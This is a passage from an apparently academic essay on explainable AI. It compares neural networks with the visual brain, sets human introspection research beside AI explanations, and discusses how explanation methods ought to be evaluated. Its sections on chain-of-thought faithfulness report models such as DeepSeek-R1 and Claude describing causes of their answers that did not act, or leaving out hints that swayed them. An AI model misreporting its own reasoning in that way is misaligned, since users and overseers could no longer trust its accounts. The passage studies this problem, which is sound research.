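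Their experiment establishes a causal claim, because they changed the image and the V4 site responded as they had intended. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023), a review, presents experiments of this kind as a step beyond correlation for the same reason. But the experimenters intervened only on the image in front of the monkey, so on its own the experiment shows nothing about how the brain turns the image into a response.

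Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, accept that Bashivan and colleagues achieved control but deny that this explained how the brain recognises objects. One of their objections is that the knowledge that made control possible is in the network's weights. Engineers usually work out how something operates before they learn to control it, but here control came first, and the experimenters still could not say what the V4 sites do.

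Grujičić and Illari also object that the experiment stopped at V4. It traced the neural response back to the image but did not follow its effects on later brain areas or the monkey's behaviour, so we don't know what the response contributes to recognition. And when a site fires beyond its usual maximum, it may not be working as it does in ordinary vision. They say that such an intervention might satisfy an engineer but not a physiologist.

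These objections limit what we can conclude from control, but it is still useful evidence. A model that had picked up only accidental correlations would probably have failed when researchers tested its images on a real brain. Control rules out many bad models, although it may leave several good ones that work in different ways.

### Putting brain recordings into a network

To show that this is a real problem, Grujičić and Illari compare the V4 experiment, which used a network to control a brain, with a 2022 study in which Sexton and Love put brain recordings into a network.

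Researchers usually compare a layer of a network with a brain area by measuring how well one predicts the other, or whether pictures that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Sexton and Love pointed out that a layer and an area could match in ways unrelated to recognising objects. For instance, activity in both might vary with the brightness of a picture even if neither uses brightness to identify what is in it.

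Researchers showed the same picture to a brain and a network, converted the brain recording into the format of one of the network's layers, and replaced that layer's activations with it. The rest of the network then ran as usual. If it still gave the picture the right label, the recording must have contained information that the network could use to label the picture.

Earlier studies had matched early brain areas with early layers and later areas with later layers. Bashivan and colleagues followed this pattern when they controlled V4 using a part of the network corresponding to it. But Sexton and Love found that every area of the ventral stream, including the earliest, worked best in the network's later layers. They suggested that later areas such as IT send information back to earlier ones, so even recordings from V4 contain information about the kind of object in the picture.

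Grujičić and Illari conclude that more than one account of the mechanism fits the evidence. Both studies used interventions, but they matched parts of the network to parts of the brain differently, and someone who wants to know what V4 does can't accept both matches.

The conflict may be smaller than they suggest. Bashivan and colleagues showed that one part of a network was good enough to control V4, but a later layer might also have worked. Sexton and Love's test favours later layers, where information about the object's category is easy to use. As they noted, a V4 recording could contain such information and still consist mostly of responses to simpler features. The two studies may therefore have tested different things about V4. This supports the main point, since neither result fully explains what the area does.

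The philosophers Grujičić and Illari suggest building networks around a specific hypothesis about which layer represents which brain area. At present, researchers train a network to label pictures and then look for matches between its layers and brain areas, so the result depends on how they measure a match. Grujičić and Illari do not dismiss these experiments, and they accept that learning to use networks for new purposes can itself be a gain in understanding.

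According to Kar and colleagues, making a network interpretable in AI means showing how its parts contribute to its output, but neuroscientists also need to know which parts correspond to brain areas, or to processes such as feedback from later areas to earlier ones. An AI researcher could know exactly what a unit does in a classifier, but if nothing in the brain corresponds to it, a neuroscientist would learn nothing about vision from its feature visualisation or its place in an attribution map.

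### Better networks that are worse models of vision

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue that networks that are better at labelling photographs no longer tend to predict the brain better. For about a decade they had tended to, so neuroscientists could hope that the correspondence between networks and brains would improve without much effort from them.

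Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting recordings from monkey IT, up to an accuracy of about 70%, where the best of them accounted for roughly half of the variation in neural responses. Among more accurate networks, the match got worse. A second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes, showed a similar reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels photographs more accurately than people do, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

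For their third comparison, Linsley and colleagues used attribution maps. They compared gradient maps from hundreds of networks with data from an online game called ClickMe, in which people had marked the parts of photographs they thought were important for recognising the object. The match was best for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist tampering, and dropped sharply for more accurate networks, which often relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

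In this comparison, the gradient can miss causes, and the human maps record what people thought was important, which may not be what their own recognition depended on. However, the parts they marked helped other people recognise the objects more than parts that stood out visually. The recordings from IT have neither weakness, so the agreement between the three comparisons makes the overall conclusion more convincing.

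Muzellec and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since the more accurate of their 11 networks were also more like people (a correlation of 0.90). But they tested accuracy on only ten kinds of object, and measured likeness by whether the same pictures were hard for networks and people. Linsley and colleagues tested far more networks, about 30% of which labelled ImageNet photographs as accurately as people. A sample of 11 could easily miss a reversal that happens only among the most accurate networks.

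The reversal is also hard to reconcile with Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks force brains and networks towards similar solutions. They could reply that labelling huge collections of internet pictures differs from the task that shaped primate vision, but that would mean training a network on a hard task is not enough to make it a good model of the brain.

The newest classifier may therefore be a poor choice for studying vision. An attribution map could be completely faithful to such a network and still mislead us about human vision, because the network relies on things that people ignore.

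Linsley and colleagues think deep networks can still be good models if researchers train them differently. Their method, harmonization, trains a network to produce attribution maps like the ones people drew, as well as to get the label right. Harmonized networks matched IT recordings better than before, although they had not been trained on them. That improvement is more informative than the human-like maps, which the networks were trained to produce.

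## Whether stated reasons report the causes of behaviour, in people and in machines

When someone tells us why they bought a coat, we usually assume that the reason they give is what made them buy it. Buckner's defence of networks depends on the claim that this assumption is often wrong, and that people's reasons are no better a guide to causes than the explanations we get from machines. Psychologists have been testing the part of this claim that concerns people for about fifty years.

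### Causes that people did not mention

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left one by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

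Nisbett and Wilson did not know why position mattered, but they suggested that people may have followed a shopper's habit of looking at everything before choosing, which would favour the last pair they examined. If so, position affected the choice through the order in which people compared the stockings. Someone who said "this pair felt a little better than the others" might then have been describing a real step in the decision, although they were wrong about the stockings and had missed the effect of position.

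In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent". When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers.

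These figures show that the students as a group overlooked a cause, but not which students did. If a cue raises the share of students who give the expected word from 10% to 20%, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway, and their explanations may be correct.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, just as they would explain a stranger's. The best evidence is a study in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without certain passages. Including a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had made the scene more moving. Students who read the scene without it predicted almost exactly the same influence. The two groups agreed so closely because they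 shared a mistaken idea of what moves readers.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers developed a related theory in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), which Buckner relies on. Carruthers argues that people work out their own beliefs and motives with the same ability they use to interpret others. They have more evidence about themselves, such as their inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret it. Buckner adds that these interpretations serve largely social purposes. They help people to be accepted, to think well of themselves and to control what they do next, none of which requires an accurate account of the past. He cites patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres. When experimenters showed only the right hemisphere an instruction to walk, a patient got up. The left hemisphere, which handles most language, had not received the instruction, but the patient still gave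 a reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen.

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the experiments relied on unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one experiment found clear evidence that participants had access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but argued that this had hardly biased the results, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. That is a reasonable defence of the individual studies, but we can't use cases chosen this way to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

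### Reasons for choices that people had not made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

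Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Including cases where they said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. Even when people had as long as they liked and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Raters who did not know which choices were genuine found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of genuine choices.

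Some explanations cited features that only the swapped face had, so those features could not have been the reason for the original choice. Others fit only the face the person had actually picked. For example, one person said "she smiled" while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many explanations were too general to match to either face.

People may have noticed and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled this out, but a later experiment makes the answer less clear. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers written by AI systems and then swapped 200 of the choices. Participants caught only 9% of the swaps, but 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

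The effect extends beyond pictures and text to food and drink. At a supermarket tasting stand, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let people choose between two jams or two teas and then switched the contents of the containers. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in a choice, and that a listener can't tell this from how the reasons sound. The experiment does not establish the more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which made-up reasons are normal and true ones are the exception. Switching the photographs gives people false information about what they chose, and someone holding a photograph will naturally look at it for reasons. When nobody has switched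 the photograph, the same habit may lead them to the feature that first attracted them.

### When people do know how they chose

Measuring accuracy in ordinary choices requires an independent estimate of what drove them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, obtained one by having each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described in a table of nine attributes. In the simplest model of such choices, a person gives each option a value

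V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

and picks the option with the higher total. Here a₁ to a₉ are the option's scores on the attributes, and w₁ to w₉ are the weights the person gives them.

Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 values A at 0.715 and B at 0.555, and chooses A. With the weights swapped, the values are 0.33 and 0.775, and the person chooses B. Given enough choices, a researcher can estimate the weights. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, because only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

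Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. To test whether participants were just guessing from their own behaviour, the researchers paid an observer to estimate the same weights from each person's choices. The table gives the average correlation between the reported weights and the fitted ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Choices | People reporting on themselves | Observers |
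|---|---|---|
| Homes, same list for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different list for each person | 0.86 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these people lowered the two averages for homes only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. People knew less about their method than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

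The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

Nisbett and Wilson had said that people's reports will be accurate when the real causes are noticeable and plausible. Nine attributes printed in a table are both, so the high correlations fit their theory. The observers' lower scores do not, because if people explained their choices only by common sense about causes, observers with the same common sense and the same list of choices should have done equally well. Carruthers can accept the difference more easily, because someone choosing a home may think "too much traffic" and later use that thought as evidence about what mattered, whereas an observer never hears it.

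Morris and colleagues also gave participants a list of the possible causes and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The list did not include position on the screen, so participants who tended to choose the home on the right would not have been asked about it, and the stockings study suggests that few would have volunteered it. The researchers accept that influences may be harder to notice when they are not set out in a table, and that people may be less accurate, or less frank, about choices involving social bias.

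These results weaken the general claim that people don't know why they act. Overall, the human evidence suggests that people are often right about how much weight they gave to considerations they had in mind, but often fail to notice influences they weren't considering. These unnoticed influences matter most when we suspect that a decision was biased.

### Machines that borrow human reasons

Engineers have built systems that give reasons without any direct causal link to the decision. Upol Ehsan and colleagues (2018) recorded what people said about their moves while playing *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road. They trained a program to match those remarks to game situations. When a separate network made a similar move in a similar situation, the program could supply a suitable remark. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that the factors in the remark had no direct causal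 link to the move.

People in the study compared this "rationalizing" robot with one that only announced its moves and one that displayed numerical confidence values. They liked the rationalising robot best, and Buckner reports that the more causally accurate the account, the less they liked it. But announcing a move does not explain it, and a confidence value shows how strongly the network favoured a move but not what in the game made it do so. Nobody in the study saw an account that was both accurate and easy to follow, so the ranking does not show that people prefer falsehoods.

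A remark from this system, such as "I moved left because a car was coming", could still happen to be true. The car may well have caused the network's move, as it caused the human player's. We could test this by removing the car and running the network again. The remark itself is no evidence that the car caused the move, because the program would produce the same remark for any network that made the same move in the same situation.

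In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) distinguished justifications from introspective explanations, which reflect how a network reached its decision, and tried to provide both in one system. Their network answers a question about a photograph and then writes a sentence defending the answer. It learned to do this from sentences that people had completed, such as "I can tell the person is juggling because…", so its justifications imitate human ones.

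The network also produces two maps of the photograph, one for the answer and one for the sentence. Each comes from a set of attention weights, which control how much each region contributes:

s = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ describe the regions, α₁ to αₙ are the weights, and the network uses the sum s to produce the answer or the sentence. For a photograph of a skier, the answer map highlighted the skis and legs. The sentence also mentioned the snowy hill, and its map covered different evidence. Park and colleagues point out that the network therefore need not justify an answer with the same evidence it used to reach it.

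The answer map is closer to a causal account than anything in the *Frogger* system, because a region with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. It is still incomplete, because the description of one region can contain information from the regions around it. A high weight on the skis therefore does not prove that the snow was irrelevant. Hiding the snow and asking the question again would be a better test.

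### What language models write about their answers

Language models can write fluent explanations of anything, including their own answers, so they don't need a separate program to supply reasons. In 2025 Anthropic compared one such explanation from its language model Claude with what happened inside the model. When Claude added 36 and 59, one route estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

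That description is a good justification, because anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is correct. But it is false as a report of causes, because the model did not carry anything. This probably happened because Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, while training separately produced whatever calculation gave correct sums. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* concludes that the model has no access to its own algorithms, but one wrong description is too little evidence for such a general conclusion.

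Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer and use that text in computing the answer, so the reasons they state can be causes of it. To test whether they are, researchers have cut the text short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises tests of this kind on Claude models, in which the answer depended on the text much more for some tasks than for others.

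The text may also leave out something that affected the answer. To measure this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the answer switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions its influence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

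Young's March 2026 study tested 12 open-weight reasoning models over 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency, doing so in 35.5% of cases.

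How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the type of hint than on the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The figures also depend on how responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

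Young also searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. To show suppression, he would have to find that answers omit hints more often than equally important considerations. Either way, when an answer omits the hint, a user who sees only that answer does not learn of the hint's influence.

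These rates are higher than those of the students, who almost never mentioned the word pairs, but a hint that states an answer is also far more conspicuous than "ocean-moon". The comparison therefore does not show that models disclose influences more readily than people do.

### Whether models can report their internal states

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Self-Interpretability*. They gave the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a test much like the one Morris and colleagues gave people. They first trained the models on choices by 100 imaginary characters. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes. The researchers had randomly set how much weight each character gave each attribute and never showed the models these weights, so neither common sense nor the training text could supply the right answer.

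After this training, the models made new choices that largely followed the hidden weights. In separate conversations, where they could not see those choices, they were moderately accurate in reporting how much weight they gave each attribute. The reported weights had a correlation with the weights they actually used of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not been trained on the characters, scored 0.10 and −0.01 when guessing the same weights. Practice at reporting weights for some characters raised the correlations for other characters to about 0.75. It also made the models' reports more accurate when they chose for new characters using preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

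Plunkett and colleagues consider this similar to human accuracy, giving 0.80 as the highest correlation found in people. But Morris and colleagues found 0.86 in one of their studies, among people who had no practice at reporting. The two sets of figures are also not strictly comparable, because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the attributes of all the characters.

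They do not claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose as if ceiling height mattered may also make it more likely to write that ceiling height matters, without the model using any information about its own workings. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know what drives the choices, as long as the reports stay accurate, but it matters a great deal if developers hope to rely on such reports about processes they can't check.

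More direct tests have given weaker results. Researchers can add a pattern of activations that represents a concept and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. Wu cites work in which even the best models succeeded only 20% of the time.

Wu also ran a version of the choice blindness experiment on 15 language models. Each model chose between two texts, and the experimenter then calmly referred to the other one as its choice. Nine of the models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, far less often than people do, but they could check their earlier explanations, which were still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still detected nearly every false claim, although Wu's summary of the study presents DeepSeek-R1's increase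 as if it were typical.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026) shows how a model can explain a choice that had no earlier reason. In the experiment it describes, researchers told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options, but the models did not choose anything at that point. Every run had the same text so far and therefore the same internal state, yet when the researchers asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. Once a model had named an option, its explanation fitted that option.

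The explanations resemble those of Johansson's participants, who justified choosing whichever face they were holding. But when the researchers wrote a secret choice and a reason for it into the conversation beforehand, the models reported both, so they could report a reason accurately when there was one.

### What a true reason would require, and of whom

Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan and gives low income as the reason. This reason justifies the refusal if low income makes repayment unlikely enough to refuse. It correctly identifies the cause if the program would have approved the same application with a higher income. But it could be correct by luck. To report the cause, the stated reason must depend on it, so that if the program had refused because of the applicant's postcode, it would have given the postcode as the reason.

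The *Frogger* system fails this last test, because its remarks would stay the same if someone replaced the network with another that made the same moves for different reasons. The models in Plunkett and colleagues' study partly pass it, since different hidden weights led to different reports. The people in Morris and colleagues' study also partly pass it. Neither study tested whether the reasons were good, and a person who accurately reports choosing a home for its wallpaper may still have chosen badly.

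Buckner's premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. In the most comparable tests so far, people reported the weights behind their choices at least as accurately as language models that had not been trained to report them. After such training, the models were more accurate than people choosing films but less accurate than people choosing homes. His comparison holds up better for influences that people were not considering, where human reports are often wrong and models' reports are also unreliable. Even if the reasons people give were worthless as reports of causes, attribution maps and feature visualisations would be no more accurate.

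There is a good argument for asking more of machines than of people, even if people's stated reasons are no more accurate. Anyone with access to a program can test its stated reason by running it again with only the defendant's age changed, but nobody can put a judge back in the same state of mind to do the same. Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices from each person just to estimate nine weights. A program may also decide thousands of cases, so a false account of how it works can mislead everyone who tries to challenge a decision. Zerilli's view that a brief reason is often enough for such a challenge is sensible only if the program acted on that reason.

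The higher standard can do harm if people apply it to only one of the options they are choosing between. A hospital that rejects an accurate program because its explanations sometimes omit a cause may hand the decision to a doctor whose explanations nobody has tested. The hospital should first find out whether the program or the doctor makes better decisions, and whether the doctor's explanations are any more complete.

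## How explanation methods should be judged

If a hospital installs a diagnostic program, the doctor who uses it, the patient, the engineer who maintains it and the official who inspects it may all want explanations, but one explanation will rarely suit them all. No one can judge whether an explanation method works without specifying who needs the explanation and what that person will do with it.

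### Who is asking, and what for

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) argues that a program is opaque only relative to a person. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant to explaining it. The same program can therefore be opaque to a customer and transparent to an engineer.

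Zednik's example is a program that estimates the risk of lending someone money. The bank teller who enters an applicant's details has to know the right format for a date of birth. The employee who approves loans has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, and an inspector wants to know whether the program treats a foreign birthplace as a risk. If it does, the engineer fixing it needs to know which internal variables produce the effect.

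Zednik sorts these needs with a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. What-questions are about which outputs go with which inputs, and why-questions are about which features of the world the program is tracking. How-questions are about the steps between input and output, and where-questions are about the physical parts that carry out those steps. Mostly, tellers ask what-questions, applicants and inspectors ask why-questions, and engineers ask how- and where-questions. For the wolf classifier, the answer to the why-question is that it tracks snow. An inspector could use that answer to judge whether a label was justified, but the answer only describes what the classifier responded to.

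Judging an attribution map by whether its highlighted pixels together look like something recognisable is risky, because the resemblance may come from the picture alone. One view is that maps that pass this test can answer why-questions, so a map that resembles a handwritten 2 would explain why a network output "2" and not "7". But when Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, some of the maps still highlighted most of the digit, although the networks had learned nothing general about digits.

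Even a map that correctly highlights which area of an image mattered to a network doesn't show what about that area mattered. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, imagines a map that highlights a shovel. People will naturally think that the network recognised a shovel, but it may have used the colour, the shape or some combination that nobody has a word for.

For how-questions, Zednik considers feature detectors. A unit must meet three conditions to count as one: it responds reliably to the feature, other units do not respond in the same way, and it has a significant effect on the output. Feature visualisation mainly addresses the first condition. A 2018 study by Bau and colleagues also tested the third, in a network that generates pictures of churches and their surroundings. When they switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures while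 the rest still looked realistic. The explanation also helped them repair the network, because they could remove unwanted patches of texture by switching off other units.

Another of his examples shows that answering a what-question can leave a how-question open. Several networks had learned to work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One method is to finish each bracket first: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Another is to go from left to right, flipping signs where needed: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both methods give the same answer, so the output doesn't reveal which one a network uses. But after reading the 3, a network should hold the value −1 if it uses the first method and 6 if it uses the second. Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to read these values from the networks' activations and found a better fit with the second method. Zednik points out that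 probes, unlike feature detectors, give researchers no obvious way to change what the network does. The result therefore supports the second method but doesn't confirm that the networks use the values the probes found.

### Different criteria for different questions

Yao (2021) argues in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* that people use the word "explanation" for at least four things, and that each needs its own standard. A diagnostic explanation identifies what inside a model led to a particular output. An expectation explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example by proving that small changes to the input cannot alter its output. An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person. A role explanation describes the model's place in its social setting and helps people decide whether anyone should use it for a given job.

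Yao compares diagnostic explanations to an aeroplane's flight recorder. The recorder may show which instrument reading went wrong, but investigators also look at the crew, the maintenance and the rules, and recommend how to prevent another crash. Similarly, if we learn that a qualified doctor wrote a wrong prescription, we know that they were allowed to write it, but not why they got it wrong.

Yao says that researchers can evaluate whether an explanation is true separately from whether anyone understands it. A physics teacher who starts with Newton's laws gives students a theory that is false at very high speeds but much easier to understand than relativity. Yao adds that an explication should still rest on an accurate diagnosis, since otherwise people may understand something the model does not do.

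Yao's role explanations don't quite cover whether a decision was justified. A bank may be entitled to use a lending program that is wrong about a particular applicant, and that applicant will want to know whether their own refusal was justified. The table therefore treats justification as a question about a single decision. For each question, it gives a suitable criterion, a way to test it and a test that people often use instead.

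| Question | Criterion | Suitable test | Common wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the system produce this output and not another? | Faithfulness: the factors named made the difference | Change a named factor, leave the rest alone and run the system again | Ask people whether the highlighted parts look right |
| What does this unit respond to? | Correct predictions over the unit's whole range | Ask people to predict its activation for new and altered images, including middling ones | Ask whether the synthetic image is recognisable |
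| How does the mechanism work? | Correct predictions about changes to internal parts | Swap activations in cases where rival accounts predict different results | Show that a probe can read the information, or that the account gives the right outputs |
| Was the decision justified? | Good reasons, by the standards of the field | Have someone independent check the reasons against the facts and rules | Show that the explanation is faithful |
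| How does a brain do it? | Accuracy about the features that the model and the brain are supposed to share | Intervene on the brain, or use new images for which rival models predict different responses | Report how well a network labels photographs or predicts familiar recordings |

A method can do well on one row and badly on another. The impossibility theorem for complete attribution methods covers an extreme case, in which scores correctly divide up the difference from a baseline but do not reliably show which way the output would move. Averaging a method's results across all five rows would hide these differences, which users need to know about.

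Reliabilists hold that we are justified in believing a program if it is right often enough, whether or not anyone can explain its outputs. Alex London makes a similar argument, pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman replies that a doctor could still give a reason for prescribing it, namely that it had helped similar patients. A program that makes diagnoses is doing the doctor's part of the job, so it should be compared with the doctor's decision and not with the drug.

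Reliability is good evidence about a program as a whole, but weaker evidence about an unusual case. Suppose a medical program is right about 95% of patients, and one patient has a very unusual history. Software can flag the case as unusual, but Buijsman points out that this does not show whether the program handled it sensibly. Knowing which factors the program used might help a specialist judge this, though Buijsman admits that whether people catch more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question.

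Scott Robbins raises a different objection to asking for reasons. He argues that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they could write those into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Buijsman answers that we can often judge a decision without being able to write rules for making it. Most people can see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, but would struggle to write rules that identify wolves in photographs.

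### Why a map that looks right may be unfaithful

People who look at an attribution map for a "wolf" classification don't know what the classifier calculated. They can only compare the map with their own idea of how to recognise a wolf, so their judgement measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued in 2020 that researchers should not use people's judgements of an explanation's quality to measure its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the model's calculation.

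For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject scoring an explanation by how well it matches the parts of the input that people marked in advance. A faithful map of the wolf classifier would score poorly on this test, and a researcher who picked the higher-scoring method would be less likely to discover the fault.

They also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well people perform with it. Suppose a program gives correct advice 90% of the time, and doctors follow it more often when it comes with an attractive picture. The doctors will make more correct diagnoses even if the picture has nothing to do with how the program works. A hospital might reasonably welcome the improvement, but it shows only that doctors find the pictures persuasive, and that persuasion does harm when the advice is wrong.

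Faithfulness tests can show that an explanation method tracks the network's behaviour, but not that a doctor or a loan applicant will learn anything from it. To show that people learn from it, researchers have to test them on questions that have right answers.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim set out three ways to evaluate explanations. The most demanding, which they call application-grounded, uses the real task and the people who normally do it. To test explanations for a diagnostic program, researchers would give them to doctors and measure the quality of the doctors' diagnoses.

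Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but uses a simpler task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. Participants might predict a model's output, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, asked people to judge which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. Researchers instead measure a stand-in for the quality they want, such as the number of steps in a decision tree. This is cheap and suits early work, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think it makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the type of model or explanation is useful. Deletion tests and the weight-randomisation test also need no participants, but they check whether a method is faithful or responds to the network, not whether people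 can understand its explanations.

The levels differ in cost and realism, and a higher level does not answer every question better. A trial with doctors is the best way to find out whether explanations improve diagnosis, but a poor way to find out whether they are faithful, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an early, careful test of whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They collected over 2,100 answers from 32 students, who predicted the outputs of two classifiers, one that judged film reviews and one that estimated people's incomes from tables of personal data. In one task, students predicted outputs for new inputs before and after studying explained examples. In the other, they saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted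 the output for an altered version of that input.

Two precautions made the results easier to interpret. Students had to predict the classifier's answers on new inputs without seeing explanations for those inputs, because an explanation can give away the answer. The researchers also balanced the cases so that the classifier was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, a student could have done well by working out the correct answer and assuming the classifier gave it too.

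Only two of the five methods clearly helped, each in limited circumstances. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points, and a method that showed similar past cases helped students predict the effect of changing an input. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them, which is a good reason not to replace such tests with a satisfaction survey.

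Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested attribution maps for image classifiers on 1,150 people. The maps helped participants predict the outputs of a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background, and of a classifier that sorted leaves, a task most people do not know how to do themselves. But when participants had to predict a classifier's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the maps gave them no useful advantage. One possible reason is that a map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, and in these photographs the network may have used the right parts and still chosen the wrong label. The usual automatic measures of faithfulness also did poorly at predicting which maps would help people.

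The measured benefit of an explanation depends heavily on the design of the test. In Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues' control experiment, people scored up to 60.0% with uninformative examples. If another study reports 65% and compares it with the 50% expected from guessing, most of the apparent benefit may not come from the explanation. In Colin and colleagues' main study, participants could usually locate where a direction was active, but this doesn't show that they could predict the output of the whole network.

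Participants in Görgün and colleagues' 2025 study only rated and described the images, so the study did not test prediction. Even a good test of prediction does not fully test knowledge of causes. A person can predict a program's scores well and still name the wrong factor, as in Zerilli's example of race and criminal records. Researchers can make the test harder to pass by including cases where factors that usually occur together do not.

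### Choosing between explanations that fit

Sometimes two explanations both pass the available tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied the same small network and published incompatible accounts of its mechanism. Experiments on small networks have also shown that many explanations can be consistent with the results of interventions, so researchers need other grounds for preferring one.

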